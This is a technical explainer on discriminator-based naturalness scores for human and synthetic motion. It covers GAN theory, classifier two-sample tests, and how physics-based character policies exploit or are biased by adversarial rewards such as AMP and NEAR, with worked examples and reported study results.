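# Discriminators that tell human from synthetic motion, used as a measure of naturalness

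## What a discriminator's score measures

A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell human from synthetic movement. It takes a sample of movement, such as a recording of someone walking or a simulated character's walk, and returns a number. Researchers in animation, robotics and games often treat that number as a measure of how natural the movement is.

The method comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other: a generator that turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator that estimates the probability that a sample came from the training data rather than the generator. Their samples were images, but the mathematics also applies to other kinds of data. Discriminators are attractive for movement because they need only examples, and nobody has a satisfactory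 formula for naturalness. Rules such as symmetry, stability and low effort help with some behaviours but not others, and Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) note in *AMP* that such rules often need careful rebalancing for each new task.

A discriminator's reference data are the examples it is trained to label human. These can be recordings, an animator's keyframes or a simulator's output. In the last two cases, "human" means whatever the animator or simulator produced. The naturalness score is either the discriminator's output for a behaviour or the share of samples it labels human.

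Researchers use the score in three ways. The first is to help judge the output of a finished generator. The second is to train a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses a character's or robot's next action. Peng and colleagues do this with their adversarial motion priors, which reward the policy for behaviour that scores well. The third is to constrain an adversary. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023) searches for human movements that make an assistive robot fail, and uses a discriminator to keep the simulated people close to ordinary movement. Most of the problems with these scores arise in the second and third uses, where an optimiser works against the discriminator.

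### What goes in

Motion data is usually a sequence of skeletal poses, each given as joint positions or bone rotations (Sui, Ghosh and colleagues, *A Survey on Human Interaction Motion Generation*, 2025). A discriminator may receive a single pose, a pair of successive states, or a whole sequence, and this choice limits what it can detect.

Shuffling the frames of a recorded walk leaves every pose a real human pose, so a discriminator that receives one pose at a time cannot detect the change. A discriminator that receives pairs of successive states will detect the impossible jumps between frames. It will still miss a character that walks well but turns round every third step, because no single pair of states is odd. Detecting that pattern requires a longer window, but there are far more possible sequences than poses, so the same recordings cover them more thinly.

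Removing inputs can never raise the best accuracy a classifier could reach, and often lowers it. Any finding that generated motion is "indistinguishable" from human motion therefore depends on which inputs the classifier received.

### The score as a ratio of frequencies

A sample x has density p(x) in the human data and q(x) in the synthetic data. If only a few behaviours are possible, p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies with which people and the generator show each one. Suppose the discriminator trains on equal numbers of human and synthetic samples.

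The usual training objective is cross-entropy, which rewards a high value of log D(x) on human samples and a high value of log(1 − D(x)) on synthetic ones. The contribution of any one x to the total is

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

The slope of this expression with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D). It equals zero at

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

and that is the optimal discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues prove this as their first proposition. The derivation assumes that D can take any value at each x independently of its value everywhere else, an assumption that an exercise in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs spells out. Real networks do not satisfy it. They have a limited number of weights, they learn from limited data, and a change at one input shifts the output at similar inputs. The formula describes what a discriminator approaches under good conditions.

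For an ideal discriminator, the odds assigned to "human", D/(1 − D), equal p/q, the ratio of the density of human motion to that of synthetic motion. If the numbers of human and synthetic samples differ, the odds equal this ratio times a known constant, as *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out. So an ideal score measures how much more often people produce a behaviour than this particular generator does.

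For example, suppose people crossing a room do one of three things, and a generator imitates them but gets how often each occurs slightly wrong.

| Behaviour | People (p) | Generator (q) | Optimal score, cross-entropy | Optimal score, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight across | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| Stops halfway | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Turns back | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

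Walking straight across is the most common thing people do, but it gets the lowest score because the generator does it even more often. Turning back is rare, but the generator never does it, so it gets a perfect score of 1 and would even if people did it only once in a thousand crossings. The scores depend on the generator as much as on people. If the generator walked straight across only 30% of the time, the same walk would score 0.63 with no change in the human data.

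A perfect imitator produces every behaviour as often as people do, so the discriminator scores everything 0.5. A score above 0.5 means that the generator produces that behaviour less often than people do. This is useful for correcting the generator, but it does not mean that the behaviour is more human than average, as "naturalness" suggests.

How well a generator does also depends on which version of the naturalness score a study reports. In the example, the discriminator's average output over the generator's samples is 0.46, close to the ideal of 0.5. But if the discriminator labels every sample that scores above 0.5 as human, it labels 30% of the generator's samples as human, compared with 50% of the samples from people.

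### The least-squares version

Many discriminators of movement use a different loss, which comes from Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their complaint about cross-entropy was that it gives the generator almost no gradient from synthetic samples that already lie on the "real" side of the decision boundary, even when those samples are far from any real data. They replaced it with a squared error. With the label +1 for human samples and −1 for synthetic ones, the contribution of each x is

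p(x) (D(x) − 1)² + q(x) (D(x) + 1)²,

and setting the slope to zero gives

D(x) = (p(x) − q(x)) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is the cross-entropy score doubled, minus one, so it ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. A perfect imitator scores 0 everywhere. The ranking of behaviours does not change, and the reasoning above still applies.

The two losses differ in what the generator ends up minimising. Under cross-entropy with an optimal discriminator, Goodfellow and colleagues show, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. Under least squares, Mao and colleagues arrive at a quantity of the chi-squared type, the integral of

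(p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x)).

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. For the room-crossing generator, it is about 0.15. The result holds when the generator aims for a score of 0, halfway between the two labels. Peng and colleagues cite it for adversarial motion priors, but their reward peaks at a score of +1, so the result applies less directly to their method than their text suggests.

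### Accuracy and total variation distance

Instead of averaging the scores, one can ask how often the discriminator gets the source right. The best possible classifier looks up which density is larger at x and answers accordingly. With equal class sizes its accuracy is half the integral of the larger of p(x) and q(x), which works out as

best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

TV is the total variation distance, half the integral of |p(x) − q(x)|. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same relation as a smallest achievable error of 1/2 − TV/2.

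In the example, the frequencies differ by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The total variation distance (TV) is half their sum, 0.2, so the best possible accuracy is 60%. The best classifier answers "synthetic" for walking straight across and "human" otherwise. It is right for 70% of the generator's samples and 50% of the human ones, which averages to the same 60%.

This reading requires equal class sizes. If 90% of the test samples are human, a classifier that labels every sample human reaches 90% accuracy without having learned anything. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) gives the general result that when the two distributions are identical, the lowest possible error equals the smaller class's share of the samples.

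A real classifier can't be more accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the total variation (TV) distance between human and synthetic motion. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that this distance is at least twice the expected accuracy, minus one. An accuracy of 80% therefore guarantees a distance of at least 0.6. At 50% the bound is zero, which holds for any two distributions. If the classifier in the example were told only whether the person stopped halfway through each crossing, its accuracy could not exceed 55%, although the true distance would be the same as before.

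High accuracy is therefore strong evidence of a difference, but accuracy near 50% is weak evidence of similarity unless there is independent reason to think the classifier is good. Tao and colleagues show that the true distance between the distributions exceeds the estimate by exactly twice the difference between the classifier's error and that of the best possible classifier. For Gaussian data, they also show that the error bound on the estimate shrinks as the two distributions move apart, so the guarantee is weakest when the synthetic behaviour is nearly right, which is when people would claim success.

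### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test uses a classifier to decide whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, trace it to a 2003 paper by J. H. Friedman. They label the samples by source, shuffle them, and split them into a training set and a test set. They then train a classifier on the training set and compare its accuracy on the test set with the accuracy expected by chance.

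If the two sources are identical, the classifier has a 50% chance of getting each answer right, so its accuracy on n held-out samples approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 100 test samples, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, and a test at the 5% significance level needs about 58% accuracy to reject chance. An optimal classifier reaches 60% accuracy on the room-crossing generator, and by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for statistical power, it would detect the generator only about 64% of the time. With 400 test samples, the threshold drops to about 54% and the test detects the generator about 99% of the time. A small study may therefore find "no significant difference" only because it has too few samples to detect one.

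The calculation assumes that test samples are independent, but neighbouring frames from one recording are strongly dependent on each other. A thousand frames of a single walk are therefore closer to one independent sample than to a thousand. If frames from that walk appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier can also recognise the walk instead of learning how human motion differs from generated motion.

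Lopez-Paz and Oquab then tried the test on GANs that generated pictures of bedrooms and faces, using 10,000 held-out examples for each. Tests that worked directly on pixels separated real from generated images almost perfectly for every GAN, whether its pictures looked good or bad, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern even in visually appealing pictures. The accuracy figures correctly reflected a difference between the distributions, but they were useless for ranking the generators by how their pictures looked.

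To fix this, the two authors first passed all the images through a network pre-trained on a large set of natural photographs, then ran the tests on its features. The test statistics then spread out enough to rank the generators. They admit that those rankings are hard to check objectively. The result also now depends on which differences the pre-trained network preserves.

The checkerboard resembles what researchers call a shortcut, a feature that separates the two training sets but has nothing to do with how people move. Motion data can contain many possible shortcuts. Sui and colleagues mention that inertial sensors drift and that depth cameras lose fine detail. If the human recordings contain sensor drift and the simulated ones do not, a discriminator can reach high accuracy by detecting drift. A policy rewarded by such a discriminator could raise its score by imitating that drift.

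### Frozen, co-trained and fresh discriminators

So far the generator has stood still. Once something optimises against the discriminator, it matters a great deal whether the discriminator keeps learning.

A frozen discriminator is one that no longer updates while a generator or policy trains against it. If the scores in the table are fixed and the generator is trained to maximise its average score, it will learn to turn back every time, because turning back scores 1, while walking scores 0.42 and stopping 0.57. Its naturalness score is then perfect, but people turn back in only a tenth of their crossings, and the total variation distance has risen from 0.2 to 0.9.

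A new discriminator trained on the optimised output gives turning back a score of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and the other two behaviours a score of 1. The best classifier labels a sample synthetic whenever the subject turns back. It is right about every generated sample and wrong only about the 10% of people who turn back, so it identifies the source 95% of the time, up from 60% before the optimisation.

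A generator exploits a discriminator when it raises the discriminator's score without coming closer to human behaviour, as judged by a newly trained discriminator or by people. This can happen even if the original discriminator was optimal for the generator it trained on, because the generator has changed since then.

The outcome is also a case of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few of the behaviours found in the reference data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", and said that training the generator too much without updating the discriminator could cause it. A frozen discriminator is the extreme case, since it is never updated while the generator trains.

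A co-trained discriminator updates in alternation with the policy or generator it scores. In the example, turning back would score only 0.09 after the discriminator's next update, which would remove the incentive to do it. This is the main defence against exploitation, but it could also lead to endless cycling. If the generator again moved entirely to the highest-scoring behaviour, it would switch to walking or stopping, the discriminator would lower that behaviour's score, and the generator would switch again. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator converges to the human distribution if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the generator moves in small steps. In their experiments they made one discriminator update per generator update, which is far from reaching the optimum each time.

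Co-training also makes the score hard to interpret as a measurement. The discriminator changes during training, so a rising score does not mean that behaviour has become steadily more human. Theory predicts a final score near 0.5 for a perfect imitator, but a discriminator too weak to tell imitated from human motion would give the same score. Lopez-Paz and Oquab add that a discriminator trained alongside a GAN may have over-fitted to particular artefacts of the generator and so make a poor test.

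Their alternative is to train a discriminator from scratch on the final behaviour, after optimisation has ended, and test it on held-out samples. The generator has had no chance to adapt to this discriminator. The discriminator can still be weak or rely on a shortcut, but its accuracy can at least be interpreted as the previous two sections describe. For a policy trained on a discriminator's reward, the training score is a poor substitute for this accuracy.

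### Three claims and two errors

"The discriminator cannot tell the difference" can slide into much larger claims. It helps to keep three apart.

*This classifier cannot tell.* A held-out accuracy near 50% supports this directly, for one architecture, one set of inputs and one quantity of data.

The claim that no classifier can tell human from synthetic motion means that the total variation distance between the two distributions is zero, or too small to matter, on the inputs in question. No single experiment establishes this. The evidence for it grows as strong classifiers of different kinds fail, preferably ones that have detected small planted differences.

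Testing whether people can tell synthetic motion from human motion requires asking them to rate the motion's human-likeness or guess its source. A critic is a scoring model trained to predict these answers, using people's ratings or preferences instead of labels of origin.

If no classifier can distinguish synthetic motion from human motion, then people cannot either, because a human judge is also a classifier. This holds only if the judges see the same material as the classifiers, and often they do not. A discriminator may receive joint angles, for example, while the judges watch rendered video in which feet slide over the floor. One classifier's failure does not show that a better classifier or a person would fail too. People may also miss differences that a classifier detects easily, as the checkerboard images suggest.

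In the room-crossing example, the collapsed generator turns back every time, and a fresh discriminator catches it 95% of the time. A human judge who sees one clip finds nothing wrong with it, because people do sometimes turn back. The discriminator does better only because it has learned how often the generator produces each motion. A judge who sees twenty clips in a row will easily notice the oddity. Whether people can tell the motion is synthetic therefore depends on whether they rate single clips or a collection, and the two designs measure different things.

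A discriminator's score can differ from human judgement in two ways. It can penalise differences that people do not notice, because of shortcuts, faint artefacts, or any difference in frequency that is invisible in a single clip. It can also accept behaviour that people would reject, either because the classifier is weak or because its inputs leave out what people would object to. For example, a discriminator given only single poses accepts the shuffled walk.

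The second error also has a source in the theory. The formula p/(p + q) is undefined where both densities are zero, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator does not need to be defined there. A trained network still returns a score for a character whose head spins in a full circle, a motion absent from both the human data and the generator's output during training. That score is an extrapolation and may be high. Ordinary testing rarely includes such motions, but an optimiser run against a frozen discriminator moves toward any that score highly.

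Which error is worse depends on the use. In a reward, penalising differences that nobody would notice wastes training, possibly making performance on the task worse, while accepting bad behaviour lets it appear on the screen or in the robot. When the discriminator constrains an adversary, accepting impossible movements fills the list of robot failures with cases that no real person would cause. Being too strict hides failures that real people would cause, which is probably the worse outcome in a safety test.

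## Animated characters rewarded by a discriminator

In physics-based animation, a policy drives the joints of a simulated character, and a physics engine computes whether the character walks, stumbles or falls. Researchers usually train these policies by reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and shifts toward the actions with higher rewards. One common reward increases as the character's pose gets closer to the pose in a recording at the same moment. Peng and colleagues point out that the formula for pose error needs tuning by hand and that, with many recordings, an extra program has to pick the one to follow. A discriminator avoids both problems because it compares the character's motion with the whole collection of recordings at once.

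### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016) supplied the basic method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A policy and a simulator take the place of the GAN's generator, and training repeats a loop:

1. The policy controls the character for a while, producing a series of states s and actions a.
2. The discriminator trains on state–action pairs from the demonstrations and from the policy, using the cross-entropy loss.
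3. Each step of the policy earns the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)).
4. The policy updates to earn more, and the loop starts again.

A discriminator output of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.11, an output of 0.5 gives 0.69, and an output of 0.9 gives 2.30. The policy maximises the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the simulation. A discount factor γ just below 1 usually shrinks later rewards, so near-term rewards count most.

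Motion capture records where a person's limbs went, but not the commands (actions) that would move a simulated body in the same way, so the discriminator has to work without them. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017) was an early attempt at this, with discriminators that received only states. Peng and colleagues judged that the motion from such adversarial systems was still much worse than the motion from tracking methods, and designed adversarial motion priors (AMP) to match tracking's quality.

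### Adversarial motion priors, step by step

AMP starts from a set of motion clips, which don't need to be labeled or split into separate skills. Peng and colleagues took theirs from public motion-capture libraries, their own recordings and animators' keyframes. Their largest set has 56 clips of 8 people and totals 434 seconds.

The discriminator receives two successive states of the character, each reduced to the velocity and rotation rate of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. It receives no information about the task, so the same clips can train a discriminator for walking to a target or for dribbling a ball.

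Its loss is the least-squares one from the previous section, with an added term called a gradient penalty:

E_human[(D − 1)²] + E_policy[(D + 1)²] + (w/2) E_human[‖∇D‖²], with w = 10.

E denotes an average over samples, and ∇D is the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to its input features. If the output slopes steeply at a real human motion, some small departure from that motion scores even higher, and the policy overshoots. The penalty flattens the output around the human data. Of everything Peng and colleagues tested, this penalty mattered most. When they removed it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final motions had visible artefacts.

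The next step converts the discriminator's output into a reward between 0 and 1:

r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²].

An output of 1 receives the full reward of 1, and an output of −1 receives nothing. A perfect imitator, which an ideal discriminator scores 0, receives 0.75. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can average more than that against an optimal discriminator, so a higher average means that the discriminator is weak or has not kept up with changes in the policy. The reward also distinguishes poorly between good and perfect imitators. The flawed room-crossing generator of the previous section would receive 0.71, only 0.04 less than a perfect imitator.

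Finally, the style reward joins a task reward, such as one for moving in a given direction at a given speed:

r = 0.5 r_task + 0.5 r_style.

Each policy trained on 100 to 300 million samples. The discriminator trained at the same time, on both stored and new motion from the policy, which keeps the discriminator from overfitting to the most recent batch.

The results depend heavily on the clips. In a task with target speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second, policies trained on mixed locomotion clips reached 0.90 of the maximum task return. Policies trained only on walking clips reached 0.46, because the style reward discouraged running and they never ran, even when the target speed required it. The policies could also produce some movements that were not in the clips. For example, a character that fell forward tucked into a roll before getting up.

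Peng and colleagues also trained policies to imitate single clips and called the results "nearly indistinguishable" from recordings of human actors. Their evidence is a video and the average error, measured as the distance between the character's joints and the recorded ones. A tracking method had a smaller error on 18 of 20 clips. The error for walking was 3.0 centimetres with AMP and 1.8 with tracking, and the error for a back-flip was 15.0 and 7.6. They do not offer the discriminator's score as evidence of quality.

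### A discriminator that separates perfectly

A discriminator that always recognises the policy's motion as synthetic gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. In GAIL, flailing that gets a discriminator output of 0.001 earns a reward of 0.001, while a recognisable step with an output of 0.01 earns 0.01. Reinforcement learning compares the returns of different attempts, and random variation between attempts can easily hide a difference that small. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, count this among the main causes of unstable training in adversarial imitation.

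A discriminator may be able to tell recorded from simulated motion almost perfectly even when the policy is very good, because the simulated character's body differs from the actor's. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some recorded transitions may be physically impossible for the character. Their least-squares loss is meant to keep the reward informative in such cases.

Another remedy is to make the discriminator learn slowly. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices. They found that the best learning rate for the discriminator may be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, and that explicit regularisation of the discriminator matters only in harder environments, from a simulated humanoid upward. General-purpose techniques such as dropout often worked as well as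 gradient penalties. This fits with Peng and colleagues' experience, since acrobatics with a humanoid is a hard case. A discriminator tuned to train a policy well is therefore often deliberately kept less accurate than it could be, which makes it a poor basis for measuring naturalness.

The reward also keeps changing during training. Diwan and colleagues show this in a toy problem where an agent must reach a goal by following the expert's L-shaped route. AMP's discriminator kept lowering its scores for wherever the agent currently went, so the same move earned different rewards at different times. In a stylised walking task, an AMP policy improved at first, then got visibly worse after 16 million samples.

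### Mode collapse and motion that barely moves

Peng and colleagues report that AMP is prone to mode collapse when the set of clips is large and varied, and that the behaviours it leaves out might have suited the task better.

Diwan and colleagues found that policies trained with AMP or with their own method can also get stuck rocking between two poses when the recordings contain the transition between them in both directions. Each transition the character makes is then one that people also make. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives its AMP discriminator a window of five steps instead of two, which should make some of these patterns easier to detect.

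A discriminator can also give high scores to stillness. When Peng and colleagues removed joint velocities from the discriminator's inputs, a character that was supposed to roll across the ground tended to hold a fixed pose there. Velocity should in principle be inferable from two successive poses, but in practice they were not enough. Other learned measures can share this weakness. *Skeleton2Stage* (2026) scores generated dances by how well a trained policy can reproduce them in a physics simulator. Frozen and slow dances also scored highly, so the system needed an extra reward to discourage freezing.

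### Shortcuts

Zolna and colleagues' *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* is about keeping the discriminator to features relevant to the task, so that it doesn't rely on shortcuts. Character animation has many irrelevant features. The 2017 motion-capture system used a simulated body built from one person's measurements, but recordings of many people. Its designers thought that the body's dynamics almost surely bore only a limited resemblance to the real person's. A discriminator could use such a mismatch as a shortcut.

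Actions may also reveal the source of a motion. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators usually did slightly better with actions than without. But in a door-opening task demonstrated by a person, leaving out the actions worked better, possibly because human commands have recognisable patterns unrelated to opening doors.

Leaving out some of a discriminator's inputs can block a shortcut, but it also narrows what the score covers. *MESSI* (2026) trains simulated footballers with a version of AMP whose discriminator receives data about the character but not the ball. The discriminator therefore can't use the ball's motion to identify the simulation, but its score also doesn't reflect whether a humanlike kick hits the ball, which is left to the task reward.

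### Reward bias

The rewards in GAIL and AMP are never negative, so every extra step can add to the total even if the motion is poor. Suppose a stiff motion earns 0.3 per step for 300 steps, while a lifelike one earns 0.9 per step but ends after 60 because the character falls. The stiff motion totals 90 and the lifelike one 54, so the policy learns the stiff motion even though the discriminator correctly ranked the lifelike one higher.

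Discounting weakens this effect. With γ = 0.99, the stiff motion is worth 28.5 and the lifelike one 40.8, and the two are worth the same when γ is about 0.995. But if the lifelike motion ended after 30 steps, it would be worth only 23.4, less than the stiff one, even with γ = 0.99. Orsini and colleagues found that γ was among the most important settings and that values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on all their tasks.

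Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that the bias survives even a flawless discriminator. Their discriminator pays R for every step that the expert would take and nothing for any other, in a task that ends on completion. Just before the last step, the agent can finish and collect R. It can also stay in the episode, alternating between a wrong move and a right one, and collect

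R(γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …) = Rγ / (1 − γ²).

This is more than R whenever γ exceeds 0.618. At 0.99, it is about 50 times R.

Using log D as the reward creates the opposite problem. Log D is never positive, so the agent gains by ending the episode as soon as possible. Jena and colleagues showed this in small grid worlds by fixing D at 0.5 everywhere, so that the reward carried no information from the demonstrations. In the simpler worlds, where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, the agents still learned to reach it, so their success rate alone was not evidence that the imitation had worked.

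Orsini and colleagues found the opposite bias in standard benchmarks. In half of their ten tasks, episodes end early when the agent fails, for example when a simulated robot falls over. In those tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards, apparently because it rewards agents for keeping the episode going. They then added an absorbing state, an artificial state that follows the end of an episode and has its own learned reward, so that ending early no longer meant zero reward from then on. This removed the advantage, which showed that much of the apparent skill at imitation had come from the bias.

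Jena and colleagues argue that the absorbing state fails when an episode can end in several ways, because the agent may learn to reach any ending. In one of their tasks, the episode ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. They propose the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is negative whenever the discriminator rates a step as more likely synthetic than human. With an ideal discriminator, a perfect imitator receives zero reward at every step, so it gains nothing by prolonging the episode or ending it early.

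AMP could be biased toward survival, since on most tasks an episode ends when any part of the body except the feet touches the ground. In the front-flip experiment, the character tended to shuffle forwards to avoid falling instead of attempting the flip. Peng and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, but reward bias would also produce this behaviour. Tracking methods can avoid the behaviour by ending the episode when the pose strays too far from the recording, but AMP can't do this because it has no particular frame to compare with. *MESSI* still uses a reward that is never negative, −log max(1 − D, 0.0001), which ranges from 0 to about 9.2.

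### Human and synthetic demonstrations

Researchers often test an imitation method by having it copy an agent trained with a known task reward. Orsini and colleagues compared these synthetic demonstrations with human ones and found that the best design depends on the source. With an absorbing state, the reward log D − log(1 − D) worked best on every task with synthetic demonstrations, while −log(1 − D) worked best with human ones. They conclude that synthetic demonstrations are a poor substitute for human data, and that methods tested only on synthetic demonstrations may perform badly on human ones.

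Only two of the ten tasks used human demonstrations, though. In one, a simulated five-fingered hand opened a door, and in the other it hammered a nail. The study measured performance by the environment's own task reward, not by how human the motion looked. The result is a good reason to distrust evaluations that use only simulated reference data, but it does not show which reward is best for animating a whole body.

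### Walking to a table: 0.5 against 0.89

*Learning Physics-Based Full-Body Human Reaching and Grasping from Brief Walking References* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports discriminator scores for both real recordings and trained policies. Comparing them shows how closely the policies matched the recordings by the discriminator's standard. The simulated character walks to a table, picks up an object and walks away. Its reference data are about 30 seconds of recorded walking, plus artificial reaching motions made by interpolating between a standing pose and a grasping pose.

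For the walking phase, they report rewards from a discriminator trained on recordings of walking. The comparison includes ASE and an "oracle" policy that also had real recordings of reaching. ASE, a later method related to AMP, first learns a set of skills and then trains a second policy to choose among them.

| Source of the walking | Discriminator reward |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.487 |
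| Oracle policy | 0.492 |
| ASE | 0.503 |
| AMP | 0.516 |
| Recordings of people | 0.892 |

The gap shows that this discriminator can still tell the policies' walking from people's, at least on average. If the figures use the same formula as the training reward, −log(1 − D), they correspond to outputs of about 0.39 to 0.40 for the policies and 0.59 for the recordings. An output of 0.5 would give a reward of 0.69. All four policies fall below that by a similar amount, so the shortfall is not specific to Li and colleagues' method.

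The gap does not measure how unnatural the walking looks. It might come from an odd gait, or from a mismatch between the simulated body and the actors' bodies that no viewer would notice. Over-fitting could also account for some of it. Orsini and colleagues warn that a discriminator may memorise its demonstrations and reward them too highly. Thirty seconds of walking would not be hard to memorise, so a fair comparison needs recordings held out from the discriminator's training.

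The scores also can't give a reliable ranking of the policies, because they differ by only 0.01 to 0.03 and have no measure of spread. AMP has the highest score of the four, but when 100 volunteers compared videos of the whole task in simple scenes, they preferred AMP to Li and colleagues' method only 14.8% of the time, and preferred the oracle to that method 38% of the time. The volunteers also saw the reaching and grasping, which the discriminator did not score, so their preferences do not strictly conflict with the scores.

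In another experiment, which gives a closer comparison, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to tell recorded reaching from interpolated reaching. It was 94.2% accurate. They then applied it to six variants of their own method, and volunteers ranked the same variants for unnatural details. With the largest share of artificial data, the classifier and the volunteers put the worst three variants in the same order but the best three in opposite orders. The classifier was therefore good at finding bad motion but did not identify the motion that people liked best. The variant that volunteers liked best averaged 4.94 points out of 5 and scored 0.849 with the classifier, while the variant that scored highest with the classifier, at 0.886, got 3.46 points from the volunteers.

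### Changing what the discriminator compares

*Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) describes Adversarial Differential Discriminators (ADD), which it uses to train humanoids. At each moment, the program subtracts the character's motion features from those of the recording. The discriminator receives only this difference, Δ, instead of the motion itself, and learns to tell the policy's differences from a difference of exactly zero. The reward is −log(1 − D(Δ)).

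This removes the hand-tuning that made tracking laborious, because the discriminator learns how much weight to give each kind of error. But a high score now means the character is close to one frame of one recording, so a natural walk half a step out of phase with the recording would score badly. *MimicKit* (2025), a software framework that includes both methods, reports that ADD tracks a wide variety of clips accurately, while AMP tracks them poorly but can still reproduce their general behaviour.

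### Reusing a frozen discriminator

AMP trains a new discriminator for every policy, which is wasteful if naturalness is the same in every task. Peng and colleagues suggest that a discriminator should in principle be reusable, but they note that its synthetic examples all come from a policy learning one task, so what it has learned may depend on that task. Another policy may go wrong in ways the discriminator has never had to detect, as the room-crossing generator did against its frozen discriminator.

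After a low-level policy has learned a repertoire of movements, Li and colleagues reuse its discriminator as part of the reward for a high-level policy that chooses among them. The high-level policy can select only movements that the low-level one can produce, which limits how it can exploit the discriminator. During the walking stage, they also use a discriminator trained alongside the task and give it twice the weight of the reused one.

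Li and colleagues' comparison also suggests that freezing has a drawback. ASE, which builds on the same kind of fixed repertoire, grasped the object in 55.7% of simple scenes, compared with 85.3% for AMP. They attribute AMP's advantage to its discriminator, which trains alongside the task and so constrains the policy less. The two methods differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence about the effect of freezing.

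### Priors trained without a policy

Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR) replaces the discriminator with a learned energy function. Diwan and colleagues add random noise to recorded transitions and train a network to find the direction back to the originals. The network thereby learns the energy function, which under their sign convention is higher for motion closer to the recordings. Training uses no synthetic motion from a policy and finishes before reinforcement learning begins, so the reward for a given motion at a given noise level never changes.

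The noise helps the network handle unfamiliar motion. The network trains at 50 noise levels, and the strongest spreads the recorded data so widely that even the flailing of an untrained policy falls within the range the network has learned. The reward starts at this level, moves to weaker noise as the policy improves, and moves back if the policy gets worse.

In six imitation tasks, NEAR and AMP did about equally well overall. Both had an average pose error of 0.51 metres in walking. The clearest differences were in speed and in jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes:

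| | People | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (m/s) | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| Walking jerk (m/s³) | 130 | 361 | 736 |
| Running speed (m/s) | 3.55 | 3.52 | 3.79 |
| Running jerk (m/s³) | 514 | 1,298 | 1,560 |

Diwan and colleagues measured the 20 runs with the highest reward, so the walks that AMP's discriminator rewarded most were 43% too fast and had more than five times the jerk of human walking. This is direct evidence that plainly unhuman motion can receive a high discriminator reward. The results may overstate AMP's faults, since these walking policies were trained on 60 million samples, fewer than Peng and colleagues used.

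NEAR had a higher pose error than AMP when it learned from a single clip (0.66 metres against 0.41 for a mummy-style walk). Its reward also often dropped suddenly when training switched to a sharper energy function. In addition, a fixed measure of closeness to the data does not reward variety. In the room-crossing example, a policy that maximised such a reward would walk straight across every time, because that is what people do most often.

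Score-matching motion priors (SMP) apply a similar idea with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026), which builds on SMP, gives the details. The program adds noise to the policy's motion at three fixed levels, and the pre-trained model predicts what noise was added. It predicts well for motion like the recordings and badly for anything else. The reward is

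r = exp(−κ × average normalised error),

where κ is a constant.

In *SMP*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim quality comparable to the best adversarial methods. They trained one model on 100 styles of movement and turned it into 100 style rewards. They describe these as stationary reward models that work for new tasks without further updates or access to the original recordings. Peng and colleagues had hoped to reuse discriminators in this way.

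Even with a frozen model, the scale of SMP's reward is not quite fixed, because SMP divides each prediction error by a running average of such errors. If that average follows the policy's progress, the same motion will earn less as the policy improves, and scores from different training runs will not be comparable. The reward is also always positive, so where episodes can end early, it still favours a character that stays on its feet over one that attempts the flip.

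## Game navigation: a classifier checked against human judges

Li and colleagues compared a classifier with volunteers on six variants of one method. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) made such a comparison its main experiment. The researchers trained classifiers to tell recordings of people playing a video game from recordings of artificial agents, asked other people to judge the same kind of recordings, and checked whether the two sets of answers agreed. The name refers to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to work out which of two respondents is a machine. If a classifier could predict people's answers, game developers would not have to recruit new judges for every version of a character.

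### The players and the agents

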